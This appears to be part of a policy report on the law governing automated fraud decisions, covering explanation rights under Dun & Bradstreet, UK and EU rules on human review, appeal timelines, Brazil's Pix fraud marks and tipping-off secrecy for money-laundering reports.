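In February 2025 the court ruled on what a person may learn about such a decision (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, C-203/22). An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court said she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. Telling her how the result would have changed with different personal data might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed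 information to the regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

Such explanations are harder to give in fraud cases because they can be as useful to criminals as to honest customers. For example, "We would not have frozen your account if the receiver's account had been older" is a clear explanation for an honest customer, but it would also help a criminal choose the next mule account.

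### The UK's more permissive rule

The UK has moved away from the EU's approach. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles turn a general ban with exceptions into permission with safeguards. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions. An organisation that makes a significant decision by software alone must tell the person about it and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health information.

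A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". In draft guidance, the regulator asks for a reviewer who looks at the case while the outcome can still change, has the power to change it, understands the system's limits and considers the relevant facts. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* adds that every decision needs this review, so occasional spot checks are not enough.

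Random audits don't turn automatic blocks into human decisions, and neither does an analyst's review an hour after a freeze. The review may be a good safeguard, but the customer has already lost access. If the bank instead holds a payment briefly and an analyst then refuses it, the refusal can qualify as a human decision, provided she does more than confirm the fraud score.

The UK ICO found that many employers described their automated recruitment tools as support for human decisions, but in practice there was often no meaningful human involvement, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. HMRC made a similar claim about its Child Benefit suspensions, which fall under the older version of Article 22 because they came before February 2026.

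The guidance is not final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* said the final version was expected that summer, followed in 2027 by a statutory code that courts would have to consider. On 13 November, the regulator, by then renamed the Information Commission, still called its guidance "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

### Three common cases

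| Case | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| A card payment that software declines | Usually outside Article 22, since the customer can pay another way | Usually not a significant decision, for the same reason |
| An account that software freezes | Probably within Article 22, so the bank needs an exception and may have to explain the result | Generally lawful if the bank provides the four safeguards |
| A flag that staff nearly always follow | The score may itself be the decision | Automated unless the staff's involvement is meaningful |

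The first row has exceptions, such as a declined rent payment. Repeated refusals on every card a customer owns may also have much the same effect as a freeze. The software often can't detect which situation applies.

In the third row, a high agreement rate does not by itself prove that staff are rubber-stamping. If 97 of 100 flags are fraud, good analysts should uphold about 97. If they uphold 98 when only 40 are fraud, at least 58 of their decisions are wrong and the review adds almost nothing. A regulator should therefore compare the agreement rate with the precision of the flags. It could also ask how long each review took and whether the analyst looked at anything besides the score.

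### Fraud detection under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on uses it lists as high-risk. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, with an explicit exception for AI used to detect financial fraud. Those duties therefore don't normally apply to a bank's card-fraud model, although the GDPR still applies to what the bank does with the model's scores. The bank could lose the exception if it also used the model to decide who gets a loan.

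The Act's high-risk list covers AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The exception for financial fraud belongs to the entry on credit, so an agency that uses a fraud model to stop someone's benefit can't easily rely on it. The Dutch childcare model would very probably be high-risk today. A scheme like HMRC's, which matched records without machine learning, would be harder to classify even inside the EU, because simple rules written by people generally fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

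For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires a design that lets the people in charge do the following:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse that output
- stop the system

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. An agency could formally comply by having a trained supervisor and a stop button, while issuing thousands of suspensions that nobody had reviewed. The GDPR would then remain each claimant's main protection. Green's evidence on training suggests that telling staff about automation bias is also a modest safeguard.

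These duties were originally set to start in August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

### What makes an appeal useful

A customer can appeal only if she knows what happened. Existing EU payment law requires a bank that refuses a payment to tell the customer, give the reasons if possible and explain how to correct any factual mistake, unless another law forbids it. A message that names the payment and the documents that would settle the matter is much more useful to her than a reason such as "security".

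The speed of an appeal matters as much as the chance of winning it, because the harm from a wrongful freeze grows while the customer waits. Suppose a freeze prevents a $5,000 loss if the suspicion is right and costs an honest customer $20 a day if it is wrong. If the bank corrects mistakes within a day, freezing is worthwhile when the chance of fraud is above 0.4%. The threshold rises to 2.7% if corrections take seven days and 10.7% if they take thirty. A bank that wants to freeze accounts on weaker evidence should therefore speed up its appeals first.

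Brazil introduced a deadline of this kind in September 2026. When a bank marks a Pix user for fraud, it must reject all of that user's Pix payments except returns, and the mark lasts five years. Other banks may use the mark in their own scores, so one mistake can spread. Since 18 September, according to Zeimarani and colleagues, a bank has needed a well-founded suspicion of fraud to mark a user and has been responsible for the marks it makes. The user can contest the mark, and the bank must decide within seven days. A week is far better than five years with a mistaken mark, but it is still a long time without instant payments for a street trader who takes most of her money through Pix.

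UK customers have several routes to redress, with different timetables. Banks closed 78% of scam refund claims within five business days and 97% within 35, but the claims closed within five days made up only 60% of the money claimed, so victims with large losses tended to wait longer. A customer who disagrees with the outcome can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Frontier Economics found that most firms had one or two such complaints for every 100 claims, but four firms had between four and 13. Separately, since 19 June 2026 organisations have had to run a complaints process for data protection. They have 30 days just to acknowledge a complaint, according to Mondaq's *ICO Publishes Guidance On How To Deal With Data Protection Complaints* (2026), so this route is too slow for someone who can't buy food.

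Regulators are slower still. The Dutch authority fined Uber at least three and a half years after the suspensions ended. A fine may change how companies treat future drivers, but it comes too late to restore a driver's income during a suspension.

Appeals also show a bank some of its errors, but not all of them. Only about half of UK scam victims ask for their money back, according to a survey that Frontier Economics cites, and wrongly blocked customers may be no more likely to appeal. If 60 of 1,000 frozen customers appeal successfully, at least 6% of the freezes were wrong, and the bank needs random audits to estimate the full error rate.

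### When the bank may not explain

The law sometimes forbids a bank from telling a customer why it has stopped her money. In the UK, a bank that suspects money laundering reports it to the National Crime Agency and asks for consent before letting the payment through. The agency has seven working days to reply. If it refuses, the bank must normally wait up to 31 more days, and a court can extend that. Telling the customer about the report is a crime, known as tipping off, if it is likely to harm an investigation. The EU and the United States have similar secrecy rules.

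Banks are not allowed to tell customers about a money-laundering report because a launderer who learns of one can move the rest of the money, destroy records and warn others. The same rule applies when the customer is innocent. If the bank has confused her with someone of the same name, she could quickly clear up the mistake, but nobody is allowed to tell her about it.

In *Shah v HSBC*, a customer claimed more than $300 million in losses after the bank delayed several of his payments and would not tell him why. The High Court rejected the claim in 2012 because the bank had genuinely suspected money laundering.

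A bank that must keep a report secret can generally still make the ordinary enquiries it makes of any customer, such as asking where the money came from, as long as it doesn't reveal the report. It can also separate the cases that need secrecy from those that don't. If it holds a payment because it thinks the customer is the victim of a scam, the main purpose of the hold is usually to explain that suspicion to her. Where the bank can't give reasons, someone independent should be able to see the file and order the money's release. This would give an innocent customer a way to get an error corrected even though she can't see it. The Court of Justice chose a similar arrangement for trade secrets in the *Dun & Bradstreet* case.
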